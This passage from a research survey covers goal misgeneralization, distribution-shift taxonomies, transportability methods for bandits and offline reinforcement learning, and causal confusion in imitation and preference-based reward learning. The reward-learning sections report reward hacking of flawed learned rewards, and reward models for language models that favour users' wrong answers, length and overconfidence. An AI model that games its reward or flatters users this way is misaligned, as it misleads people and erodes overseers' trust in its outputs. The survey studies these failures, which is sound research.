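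A single model can also handle some inputs from a shift correctly and fail on others. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking a user for the unknown values. All ten examples in the prompt had exactly two unknowns, while the test expressions had between zero and three. This is a covariate shift because the correct reply to a given expression stays the same. The model handled one and three unknowns correctly. With none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables.

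### What a finer category would need

Recent taxonomies make finer distinctions between shifts. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) splits the features into two groups, z and x. In its *conditional probability shift*, P(y | z) changes while P(x | y, z) stays the same. The two-ended level fits this category if z is the wall and x is the coin, because the best end no longer follows the wall but the coin is still always at the best end. It does not fit if the two are swapped. The category therefore identifies the wall as the feature that stopped predicting the best end, which helps when looking for a proxy. It does not show whether a policy relied on the wall, and a policy that follows the coin still succeeds under the same shift.

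Barboza and colleagues classify changes by their place in the causal model:

- *Exogenous drift* changes the distribution of a variable that has no causes in the graph.
- *Endogenous drift* changes how a variable responds to its causes.
- *Target drift* changes how the label responds to its causes.
- *Confounder drift* changes a common cause that links a feature to the label.
- *Structural drift* adds or removes arrows.

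The two-ended level is a case of structural drift because the arrow from wall to coin disappears. If the modeller instead keeps the arrow and lets the coin's new equation ignore the wall, as in a selection diagram, the level is a case of endogenous drift. Either classification describes what happened to the coin and is the same for all three policies.

A fourth category, for shifts that cause goals to misgeneralize, would have the same problem. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) distinguishes *domain shifts*, which change the environment, from *task shifts*, which change the objective. Goal misgeneralization happens under a domain shift, since the designers' objective stays the same.

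The closest existing candidate is the proxy-distinguishing distribution shift that Abdel Sadek and colleagues defined. Its definition refers to a proxy reward as well as to the levels, so whether a change of environment qualifies depends on the chosen proxy. The change in the two-ended level example qualifies if the proxy is "reach the wall". It doesn't qualify if the proxy is "reach the left end", because the definition requires the share of distinguishing levels to rise. With that proxy the share is 1/2 in both training and deployment, since the coin is on the right half the time in each.

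Specifying both rewards identifies only the kind of shift in which a goal could fail. The coin-follower, the wall-follower and the broken policy all face the same proxy-distinguishing shift, so telling them apart requires a record of what each policy does when the coin and the wall are in different places. It also requires a standard for competence, because average deployment reward does not separate the wall-follower from the broken policy.

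## Transportability results for decision-making agents

Transport formulas can predict a whole policy's expected reward in a new environment, as well as the effect of a single treatment. Other results identify which actions could be best there, sometimes even when the expected reward doesn't transport.

Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, express a policy's value through the effects of its actions. Let x be an observation, a an action and Y the reward. The value of a policy π in the target environment is

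V*(π) = Σ P*(x) π(a | x) E*[Y | x, do(a)]

with the sum running over observations and actions. P*(x) comes from looking at the target environment, and π(a | x) is the policy itself, so only the last factor has to transport. Anyone who knows that factor for every observation and action can compute the value of every policy and find the best one.

If only P(x) changes between the environments, the change is a covariate shift, so the best action for each observation stays the same. If the last factor changes, the best policy may change too.

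### Which actions could be best

In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and learns which action gives the most reward. Its cumulative regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. In a *structural causal bandit*, each action sets some of the variables in a causal graph.

Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, give an example in which planners have Houston data on a blood pressure drug and must choose a policy for Boston. A hidden factor, such as diet or exercise, determines whether the drug helps. People without the factor do well only if they take the drug, and people with it do well only if they don't. The factor is present in 40% of people in Houston and 70% in Boston. In Houston, giving everyone the drug has a success rate of 0.6, and giving it to no one has a rate of 0.4.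 In Boston the rates are 0.3 and 0.7, so copying Houston's choice would be a mistake. Park and Lee report these rates, but their printed equations also require a second drug for success, which only people with the hidden factor take. Under those equations, the blood pressure drug would help no one in either city.

The graph alone can rule out some actions. In the full example, the hidden factor influences both blood pressure and who takes the second drug. Suppose the planners can set either drug but cannot set blood pressure directly. Leaving the blood pressure drug to its usual mechanism, which has no connection to the hidden factor, gives an average of the outcomes with and without the drug, so choosing the better of the two is at least as good. But taking the second drug is linked to the hidden factor, and keeping that link may work better than any fixed choice. The planners therefore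 need to consider only setting the blood pressure drug, either alone or together with the second drug. Park and Lee call these two options *possibly-optimal minimal intervention sets*.

Their algorithm, TRUCB, combines the graph with source data:

1. It lists the actions that could be optimal according to the graph.
2. It computes each action's expected reward from the source data, or an interval if the reward does not transport. An agent free to set more variables could do at least as well, so the best reward under looser restrictions is also an upper limit.
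3. It drops every action whose highest possible reward is below the lowest possible reward of another action.
4. It then acts in the target environment. Like standard bandit algorithms, it chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks with each try. If an estimate falls outside the action's interval, TRUCB moves it to the nearest end.

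In one test, the agent could set two variables, A and B. The source experiment had randomized B but not A, whose mechanism differs in the target.

| Action | Lowest possible reward | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0.1675 | 1 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0.2965 | 0.7940 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0.8325 | 1 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.2935 | 0.7960 |

With B = 0 in the source, A happened to be 1 in 83.25% of trials, and all of those trials earned the full reward. The resulting lower limit of 0.8325 rules out both actions with B = 1. Over 50,000 rounds, TRUCB had an average cumulative regret of about 48, compared with 130 for a version that had the graph but no source data. In two other tests, its regret was 39% and 55% of that version's. In the first, it couldn't drop any actions, so the whole reduction in regret came from the intervals.

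In a 2026 synthesis, Park and Lee corrected some of the graphical statements, algorithms and proofs from this and two related papers, and added new or recomputed experiments. They also relaxed the requirement that the graph be known. Observational data often fit several graphs, so their search keeps every set of variables that could be optimal in at least one of them. Their regret guarantee for transferred data still assumes that the intervals are valid.

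### When the agent observes only a proxy

The intervals above describe actions that ignore the situation. An agent that reacts to observations faces a further difficulty if the reward depends on something it can't observe, like the weather in the driving example from Deng and colleagues. With only a camera image o, the formula becomes

E*[Y | o, do(a)] = Σ E[Y | z, a] P*(z | o)

with the sum running over the kinds of weather z. The source records include the weather, so they supply the first factor. The second factor has to come from the target, where no one records the weather.

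If there are only two kinds of weather and two kinds of image, simple arithmetic gives the missing number:

P*(rain) = (P*(dark) − P(dark | clear)) / (P(dark | rain) − P(dark | clear))

Suppose that in both the source and the target, images are dark in 90% of rainy conditions and 20% of clear ones. It rains 20% of the time in the source. In the target, 55% of images are dark, so it must rain there (0.55 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 50% of the time. Suppose also that a cautious driving policy gets a reward of 0.8 in rain and 0.5 in clear weather, while a fast one gets 0.4 in rain and 1 in clear weather.

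| When the image is dark | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Expected reward, cautious | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Expected reward, fast | 0.68 | 0.51 |

An agent that reused the source rewards for dark images would drive fast in the target and lose about a quarter of a point each time. The correction requires images to be informative about the weather, because the formula would divide by zero if rain and clear weather produced dark images equally often.

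In a simulation with two kinds of context and 1,000 source records, an agent using this correction avoided the losses from reusing old estimates. It was not much better than a standard agent that started from scratch, probably because the problem was so simple. Deng and colleagues then used a neural network to infer the hidden context from 25 measurements of children and their mothers, or from images of handwritten digits. In both cases, the agent with the transport formula learned faster than one without source data. In one of the two digit settings, the inferred contexts stayed closer to the source distribution than to the target distribution, so the improvement did not require recovering the hidden context accurately.

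### Learning from records with hidden causes

Deng and colleagues assume that the source records include the hidden context. If they don't, even the ranking of actions in the records can be wrong. In an example from Park and Lee's synthesis, a clinic gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to the rest. Suppose the youngest 40% of patients would recover under treatment 0 and the youngest 30% under treatment 1. In the records, no one who received treatment 0 recovered, while 37.5% of those who received treatment 1 did. But if everyone received treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if everyone received treatment 1.

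Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of records. Liao and colleagues study the case where the records have hidden causes and come from environments that differ from the target. For example, health officials planning how to control an influenza strain in one region may have data on the same strain elsewhere, and on related strains in their own region. Neither data set alone gives the effects they need, but each may share a different mechanism with the target.

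Suppose that a recorded variable W influences the reward but does not respond to the action. Source 1 shares the target's reward mechanism, and source 2 shares its distribution of W. Then

E*[Y | x, do(a)] = Σ E₁[Y | x, do(w), do(a)] P₂(w | x)

with the sum running over the values of W. To estimate the first factor despite hidden causes, Liao and colleagues use *instrumental variables*. These influence the recorded action or W, but have no connection to the hidden causes and affect the reward only through the action or W. Which doctor happens to be on duty might be such a variable for a choice of treatment. The instruments must also vary enough to distinguish any two candidate reward functions.

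Limited data leave many reward functions plausible. The algorithm, CAT-CCB, scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them and chooses the policy with the highest score. Liao and colleagues prove that the loss from this choice shrinks as the data grow, at a rate that depends on overlap, which is how often the source data contain each combination of observation and action relative to how often the best target policy would produce it. The theorem gives no guarantee if the source data never contain a combination that the best policy would produce.

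They tested the algorithm in a simulation where they could compute the true rewards, and removed one ingredient at a time.

| Version | Error in estimated rewards with up to 16,000 records per source |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.085 and still falling |
| Source 1 only, with instruments | Levels off near 0.24 |
| Both sources, without instruments | Levels off near 0.30 |
| All records pooled, no causal adjustment | Levels off near 0.31 |
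| Source 2 only, with instruments | Levels off near 0.37 |

They also extended the method to decisions over several steps, further assuming that the next state follows a normal distribution of known spread. In a separate simulation with four states and five steps, the full method's loss fell from 0.119 to 0.005 as the number of recorded episodes per source rose from 1,000 to 32,000. Pooling the records left a loss of about 0.44. The researchers built both simulations to satisfy the assumed graph, so the results show what each ingredient contributes when the graph is right, but not how the method performs otherwise.

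### Several environments instead of a graph

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) seeks a policy with the best worst-case value over all environments, including those not in the training data. The method requires records from several training environments, but not a known graph or knowledge of which mechanisms differ. It assumes that any relationship that stays constant across the training environments will also hold in new ones.

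One approach is to look for a set of observed variables that is *invariant*, meaning that when a policy uses only those variables, the reward is independent of the environment given their values. For example, suppose a patient's recovery depends on age and on the severity of an illness, which is not observed but affects a lab reading. If hospitals calibrate their labs differently, the same reading may indicate severe illness in one hospital and mild illness in another, so the reading is not invariant, while age is. A policy that ignores the reading gives up useful information in the training hospitals to be reliable in new ones.

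If the doctors who produced the records used the lab reading to choose treatments, recovery rates at a given age can differ between hospitals just because the treatments differed. The test for invariance therefore has to correct for how the doctors chose treatments.

Saengkyongam and colleagues argue that invariance matters only if some relevant variables are unobserved. If the agent observes every cause of the reward that varies between environments, the reward for a given observation and action is the same everywhere, and ordinary learning is enough. This relies on their assumption that every environment can produce every observation. The two-ended level violates this assumption because training never puts the coin and the wall at different ends. Adding a training environment where the coin and wall are together but more often on the left wouldn't help, because following either one would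 look invariant. An environment that separated them in 10% of levels would help, but an agent that explored enough could then learn from those levels directly.

### The two-ended level under two graphs

The selection diagram for the two-ended level has S → C → R ← A. The coin blocks the only path from S to the reward, so the reward for a given choice and coin position is the same in training and deployment. The value of a policy in deployment is

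V*(π) = Σ P*(c, w) π(a | c, w) E[R | a, c]

with the sum running over the coin's end c, the wall's end w and the chosen end a. Looking at deployment levels shows that each of the four arrangements has probability 1/4. The designers can find π(a | c, w) for a trained policy by running it on levels with the coin and wall apart, without scoring it. The last factor comes from exploratory training data, in which the agent sometimes runs to the wrong end. Those data contain every combination of chosen end and coin position, and they show a reward of 1 at the coin's end and 0 at the other. They contain no levels with the coin and wall apart, but the formula doesn't need any.

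The formula therefore gives the value of every policy, including 1 for the coin-follower and 1/2 for the other two. Training records alone could not give these values because they don't show the policy's choices on separated levels, which the formula takes as input.

Suppose the agent never explored, so it ran to the coin in every record. The reward for running elsewhere could then be anything from 0 to 1. The coin-follower's value is still exactly 1, while the wall-follower's is between 1/2 and 1. Choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value, as CAT-CCB does, would still select the coin-follower.

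This depends on the arrow C → R. An alternative graph has W → R instead, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it runs to the wall. In training the coin and wall are always together, so both graphs predict the same reward for every record, including the exploratory ones. Under the alternative graph, the last factor in the formula becomes E[R | a, w].

| Policy | Deployment value if the coin causes reward | Deployment value if the wall causes reward |
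|---|---|---|
| Coin-follower | 1 | 1/2 |
| Wall-follower | 1/2 | 1 |
| Broken policy | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For any policy that uses only the coin and the wall and has a perfect training score, let q again be the probability that it picks the coin's end on separated levels. Its deployment value is 1/2 + q/2 under the coin graph, as before, but 1 − q/2 under the wall graph, so the two graphs rank these policies in opposite orders. More training data of the same kind would make both calculations more precise but would not bring them closer together. Choosing the policy with the best worst-case value doesn't help if the worst case is taken only over reward functions that fit one graph.

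A more cautious modeller could include both arrows, C → R and W → R. The formula would then need E[R | a, c, w] on separated levels, which the training records don't cover. Every policy with a perfect training score would have a value somewhere between 1/2 and 1, and the formula couldn't rank them. A search like the one in Park and Lee's synthesis, which keeps every policy that could be optimal under some graph, would have to keep both the coin-follower and the wall-follower.

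The overlap condition also depends on what the observation includes. If it includes both the coin and the wall, the training data don't cover levels where the two are separated, so the theorem gives no guarantee. If it includes only the coin, and exploration picks ends at random, the ratio is at most 2. Leaving out the wall is justified only if the wall doesn't affect the reward.

The designers can justify it because they wrote the reward rule. They could also score a single level in which the coin and the wall are in different places. If the coin is on the left, the wall is on the right, and the agent earns a reward of 1 by running left, the wall graph is wrong.

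### Learners without the graph

Transportability theory lets a modeller with the right graph compute which policy is best in deployment. Goal misgeneralization concerns the policy that training produces, and the learning algorithm normally receives only the training data. In the two-ended level, that data fits both graphs, so the theory gives no reason to expect a coin-follower rather than a wall-follower. The outcome can also depend on features of training that don't appear in a selection diagram, such as the repeated copies of the dish's position in the maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

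The work on bandits and offline learning includes learners without a causal graph, mostly as baselines. Park and Lee compare TRUCB with a standard algorithm that tries every combination of interventions. That algorithm receives rewards in the target environment, so it can correct its mistakes, unlike a policy frozen before deployment.

The closest match is the agent in Deng and colleagues' experiments that reuses source estimates. It keeps choosing whatever earned the highest reward in the source, and a modeller who has the source data can predict its mistakes because those data give it a single estimate for each image and driving policy. The incomplete versions of CAT-CCB are similar, since each settles on one wrong estimate that follows from the data and the missing component. In the two-ended level, however, the data support two different reward rules, so predicting the learner's behaviour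 would require knowing which one it adopts.

Saengkyongam and colleagues model a learner that has no causal graph but is designed to search for invariance. Their results show what such a learner can achieve, not what ordinary reinforcement learning would learn from the same data.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey (da Costa Cunha, Liu et al., 2025), includes an experiment in which agents balance a pole while receiving spurious features. CausalPPO, a variant of PPO that ignores such features by construction, reduced the performance gap by at least 99.8%. The experiment measures the benefit of ignoring spurious features, but it doesn't show which ones an ordinary agent would learn to rely on when several predict reward equally well.

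None of these works predicts which of two equally rewarded goals a learner will pursue. Richens and Everitt derive what an agent must have learned, but only for agents that adapt well to a wide range of shifts, and the wall-follower is not such an agent.

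## Causal confusion in imitation and reward learning

The features that learners rely on have been studied most closely in imitation learning, where a policy copies an expert, and in reward learning, where a network infers the reward from people's judgements. *Causal confusion* occurs when a learner relies on a correlate of the right action or reward instead of its cause.

### The brake light

*Behavioural cloning*, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a network to predict an expert's actions from the situations in which the expert took them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration of how this can fail. A car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and a network whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's recorded actions well but drives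 badly. An identical network with the dashboard masked has to respond to pedestrians instead, and it drives well. De Haan and colleagues use the term *causal misidentification* for cases where a cloned policy fails because it has mistaken the causes of the expert's actions. A sign of this failure is that the policy performs worse when given more information.

An invented example shows how easily this can happen. A recording has 1,000 moments and five pedestrians, each in the car's path for 20 moments. The driver brakes whenever someone is in the way and at no other time, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one moment earlier.

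| Pedestrian | Light | Moments | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the way | on | 95 | brakes |
| In the way | off | 5 | brakes |
| Not in the way | on | 5 | does not brake |
| Not in the way | off | 895 | does not brake |

A network that brakes only when the dashboard's brake light is on matches the human driver's actions in 99% of the recording. On the road it never brakes, because the light can't come on until it has braked.

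The light and the pedestrian are correlated because both depend on the previous moment. In de Haan and colleagues' graph, the previous state and action, Z, are a common cause of everything in the current state. The pedestrian has an arrow to the driver's action A but the light does not, so the light is associated with braking only through the path light ← Z → pedestrian → A. The driver brakes 95% of the time when the light is on. If someone switched the light on by hand at every moment, the driver would still brake only for pedestrians, which is 10% of the time.

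De Haan and colleagues therefore want the policy to model p(A | do(X)), the expert's response when someone sets the state X from outside. Between training and deployment, the environment's rules stay the same and only the equation for the action changes, from the expert's to the network's, so a selection node would point at A. The network's actions then affect the next state and can lead to situations that the expert's driving rarely or never produced.

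De Haan and colleagues induced causal confusion in five simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the input, for example as a number in the corner of an Atari game's screen. In Pong, policies with the extra number predicted held-out expert moves better than policies without it, but scored lower in play. They also report results from another team's driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where some policies received the car's past positions as well as the current overhead view.

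| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out expert driving (lower means better prediction) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts vary widely, with reported spreads of 5.72 and 2.55, but the policy without history did better on all three driving measures. The team that ran the experiment had not attributed the result to causal misidentification.

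### One policy for every candidate graph

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out which variables the expert responds to. Each of the n variables in the state either has an arrow to the action or does not, so there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. They train a single network to cover all of them by giving it random subsets of the variables, with the rest blanked out, and a list of which variables are included. The trained network therefore contains a policy for every graph.

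Choosing among these policies requires new information, which can come from the expert or from trial runs. To use the expert, the researchers run a mixture of the policies, find the states where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. To use trial runs, they let different policies act and record the total reward of each run. In both cases, they fit a simple model in which each variable raises or lowers a graph's score independently of the others, so they don't have to try every graph.

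In two control tasks with few variables, both methods identified the correct causes, and within tens of episodes trial runs brought performance close to that of policies without the extra input. On the Atari games, the researchers first compressed each image to 30 or 50 numbers. Trial runs restored performance fully in two of the three games, but expert queries did not help. The method depends on having separate variables for separate causes. When the researchers used a fixed rotation to mix the variables of one control task, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

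Trial runs work for the car because a policy that drives for itself encounters moments when a pedestrian is present and the light is off. But in the training levels of the two-ended game, the agent cannot move the coin away from the wall, so neither trial runs nor expert queries would distinguish an agent that follows the coin from one that follows the wall.

### The objection that nothing was confounded

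*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) attributes these failures to covariate shift driven by the learner's own actions, rather than to a causal problem. A state and an action are confounded if P(a | s) differs from P(a | do(s)), but the two were equal in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues because every variable was observed. A learner with limited data, or with a model too simple to reproduce the expert, makes some errors. It tends to rely on features that predict the expert's actions well, such as the previous action, so an error changes the next input in a way that causes further errors.

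The invented recording supports this. Given both the pedestrian and the light, the driver responds the same way whether the light came on by itself or someone switched it on. A flexible enough network with enough data would get all 1,000 moments right, including the ten where the light is misleading, and to do that it must follow the pedestrian. The light is confounded with braking only if the analysis leaves the pedestrian out.

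Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes by how errors grow. If a policy errs on a fraction ε of the expert's states, its total error over T steps grows as T²ε in the worst case, while the best one can generally hope for is Tε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, T²ε is 100 mistakes and Tε is 1.

- In the *easy* regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, so more data drives the error to zero.
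- In the *hard* regime, it can't, and it reaches states that the expert never visited. Avoiding the T² growth then requires asking the expert about those states.
- In the *Goldilocks* regime, it can't represent the policy exactly, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. Their method, ALICE, uses a simulator to find out which states the learner reaches and adjusts the training to match, which brings the growth back to Tε without further queries.

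They also found that common benchmarks fall in the easy regime and that plain behavioural cloning solves them, contrary to earlier reports.

Later work on robots supports the emphasis on data coverage. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, studied tasks that need memory, such as entering a seven-digit password on buttons that move between attempts. They trained part of the network to predict how many buttons it had already pressed, which is the information it needs. This improved accuracy on held-out expert runs, but on the policy's own runs accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%. They attribute this to demonstrations covering only a tiny share of the possible histories. Giving the policy a few key moments instead of the full history worked better, and in real-world tests its success rate was 70% higher than the best alternative's.

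But the argument that cloning works with unlimited data also assumes that the data cover every situation. Suppose an expert demonstrates running to the coin in the training versions of the two-ended level. The learner observes both the coin and the wall, so no hidden cause confounds the data, yet it cannot tell from any number of these demonstrations whether the expert is following the coin or the wall. Spencer and colleagues would be right to call the change in deployment a covariate shift, but the problem would remain even with unlimited data from the training levels and a perfectly flexible model.

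### Causes that the learner cannot observe

Spencer and colleagues agree that de Haan and colleagues would be right if there were unobserved confounders, because cloning would then fail even with unlimited data. This would happen with the invented recording if the learner's camera showed the dashboard but not the road, leaving the light as its only clue. The driver brakes in 5 of 900 moments with the light off and in 95 of 100 with it on. More recordings would make these estimates more precise, but a policy that picks the more likely action would still never start braking.

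Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate two kinds of hidden cause: variables that the expert observes but the learner doesn't, and noise hidden from both. They use the earlier part of each trajectory as an instrumental variable for the current state. Their algorithm outperformed earlier causal imitation methods on simulated control tasks. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis that takes a similar approach, notes that the expert's policy generally can't be recovered from such data without further assumptions. One of its assumptions is that the noise is added to the action.

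The graph can also determine whether imitation is possible. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an "imitation backdoor condition" for checking which variables a learner can safely use at each step when some causes are hidden. The most predictive variables aren't always the right ones to use. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a case where an extra variable improves predictions of the expert's past actions because it carries information about a hidden condition. Those predictions don't show how the expert would act if someone intervened to set the current state.

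### Robots that do a familiar task instead

The early experiments mostly measured how far performance fell. More recent studies of robots also record what the policy does instead, so researchers can tell whether it broke down or competently pursued the wrong goal.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a policy that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They changed the instruction or the scene in 381 trials. The robot carried out a behaviour it had learned from demonstrations, usually the original task, in 69% of trials, followed the new requirement at least approximately in 27%, and moved incoherently in only 4%. Excluding trials in which the learned behaviour was still correct raises that behaviour's share to 87%.

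The robot kept its skills while doing the wrong task. In all nine trials where the researchers swapped two objects and shifted them slightly, it reached for the object now standing where the target used to be and adjusted its path for the shift. Its vision was therefore still guiding its hand, and it was not simply replaying memorised movements.

In their demonstrations, each instruction went with a narrow set of movements. A policy that uses the instruction to choose a familiar movement fits such data as well as one that finds the named object in the scene. A policy can also rely on the scene instead of the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested robots with new instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the scene's original task in 60.9%. Removing the original task's object from the scene raised the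 average success rate of three policies from 20% to 40%.

These failures resemble the wall-follower's more than the broken policy's, but not every confused imitator fails this way. The car that follows its own brake light drives on without braking, but its behaviour doesn't obviously point to any goal, and it would be just as natural to say that it never learned to drive safely.

Blocking one shortcut can also lead the policy to another. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports that a drone policy copied its last velocity command and, when the researchers withheld that command, relied on its measured velocity instead. The paper traces an alternative to earlier work, which is to give more weight to moments when the expert's action changes. In the invented recording, those are the ten moments when the light is misleading, and counting each one 50 times would raise the error of the rule "follow the light"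 from 1% to about 34%.

### Confusion in a learned reward

In imitation, the confusion is in the policy itself. In preference-based reward learning, it can be in the reward that trains the policy. People compare pairs of recorded runs, and a network learns a score r for each run such that

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise the learned score.

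In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They generated the preferences from a known reward so they could check the result. Each reward network learned from 52,326 comparisons and had access to all the information it needed. In the table, "learned" policies maximise the learned reward and "true" policies maximise the real one.

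| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward: learned / true policy | Real reward: learned / true policy | Success rate: learned / true policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

Tien and colleagues call it *reward misidentification* when a learned reward predicts preferences well on held-out comparisons, but a policy that maximises it does badly on the real reward. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth. In front of the face, a lower signed distance means the spoon is closer to the mouth. Behind the mouth, the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon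 moves away, so the learned reward increases as the spoon moves behind the patient's head. Distance is a real cause of the reward, so removing irrelevant inputs did not solve this problem.

In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward folded the robot's arm and spun it. The learned reward gave this behaviour 45.0, against 3.4 for the policy that usually reached the target, so reinforcement learning had worked and the learned reward was wrong. If the policy had scored poorly on both the learned and the true reward, the researchers would have suspected a failure of reinforcement learning instead. They could make this check because the learned reward is a separate network that can score any run. The same check isn't possible for CoinRun agents, because their training reward was correct and the proxy appears only in their behaviour.

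The failure is reward hacking in the sense that the policy exploits a flawed learned reward. But the preferences that reward was learned from were correct, so the failure also resembles goal misgeneralization, with the system as a whole extrapolating good feedback in an unintended way. Tien and colleagues distinguish their setting from goal misgeneralization because in the latter the true reward is present throughout training.

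In the feeding task, hiding the food's position from the reward network cut the policy's success rate from 97% to 4%, although a policy trained on the real reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. Adding noise to the preferences could make policy performance collapse even when the reward network's accuracy on new comparisons did not fall. The reward networks were small and trained from scratch, so the results may partly reflect the difficulty of learning a complicated reward from limited data.

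Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six grid tasks with deliberate proxies. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. On runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, so the learned reward may favour standing still anywhere. In others, the goal has the same position or colour in 90% of training levels. Their method chooses which runs to ask about and sorts them into a single ranking. On a task with lava to avoid, its average return over five random seeds was 17.65, against 8.70 for standard preference learning.

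The standard method's spread on that task was 12.83, larger than its average, because it learned the right reward with some seeds and the proxy with others. The researchers call the frequency of such failures the decisive difference between methods, although the statistical evidence that their own method is better is weak. They also observe that causal confusion can make agents pursue the wrong goal, not just fail to pursue any goal.

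### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models use the same technique on a much larger scale. A *reward model* learns from comparisons between pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) represents this case with a graph in which the true quality of a response depends on causal attributes such as factual accuracy and relevance. Spurious attributes such as length and formatting correlate with the causal ones in the training data but do not affect quality.

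Crome has a language model rewrite responses to be better or worse on one causal attribute at a time, and trains the reward model to distinguish the versions. It also pairs responses with an unrelated question and labels them as tied, so that the reward model learns not to reward style alone. Crome raised average accuracy on a standard test of reward models by up to 5.4%, and on the test's safety questions by up to 13.2%. It doesn't need a list of spurious attributes in advance, but it relies on a language model to identify the causal ones.

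Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five reward models, including one at the top of a public leaderboard, still had biases related to length, confidence, answer order, writing style and agreement with the user. To test for agreement, they used only questions where the model scored the correct answer highest when the user gave no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user.

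| Reward model | Prefers the user's answer when it is wrong | Prefers the user's answer when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, 0.6 billion parameters, based on Qwen | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters, based on Qwen | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters, based on Llama | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI, 8 billion parameters, based on Llama | 58% | nearly 100% |

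These models could pick out the right answer, so a lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain their wrong preferences. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length, confidence and answer order by removing a single direction from the model's internal activity. The same approach didn't work for agreement, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Some newer models preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones, apparently because their developers had trained them not to favour length.

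Such a bias can also come from the preferences themselves rather than from confusion. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences that a language model expressed while following written principles. The principles discouraged flattery and excessive agreement, but the fitted reward still favoured both because the preferences did. A reward model that learns this bias has fitted its labels accurately, so more varied responses would not correct it. The paper's remedy is to prevent the fitted reward from giving a positive weight to behaviour that the developers consider undesirable.

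Correcting one bias can shift the problem to another, as with the drone. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on long responses. Its responses became shorter but more overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Training without the penalty had neither effect, which suggests the penalty caused them.

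They also prove that testers cannot reliably determine from any score on a fixed test set of responses whether a correction worked, moved the bias elsewhere or made the model worse, even if they know the true reward. The three outcomes are distinguished by how the model behaves on the responses it produces after optimisation, which differ from those in the test set. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing on these new responses and tracking several biases at once. They surveyed 30 published methods and found that none had been reported with enough evidence to certify success.

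### Whether scale removes the confusion

If enough data and a flexible enough model put a learner in the easy regime, larger models and data sets might eventually remove causal confusion. Some alignment researchers have argued that they won't, at least for models trained only to predict a fixed data set.

In the driving example, where weather is a hidden cause, the probability that a dark image meant rain was 0.53 in one region and 0.82 in a rainier one. A network trained on equal numbers of images from the two regions, without region labels, would learn a probability of about 0.71, which is wrong in both. More images of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. To predict accurately, the network would need region labels or a training mix that matched deployment.

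When developers use such a predictor to act, its own actions create situations that the data did not cover, and correlations that helped it predict may fail there. The model could then act incompetently or, if the confusion affects its goals, competently pursue the wrong outcome.

Others reply that text contains a great deal of explicit causal knowledge, and that people also learn most of their science from books, without running experiments. A large model could use that knowledge to predict the effects of its own actions. Sceptics respond that a model that can state a causal fact may not rely on it when it acts.

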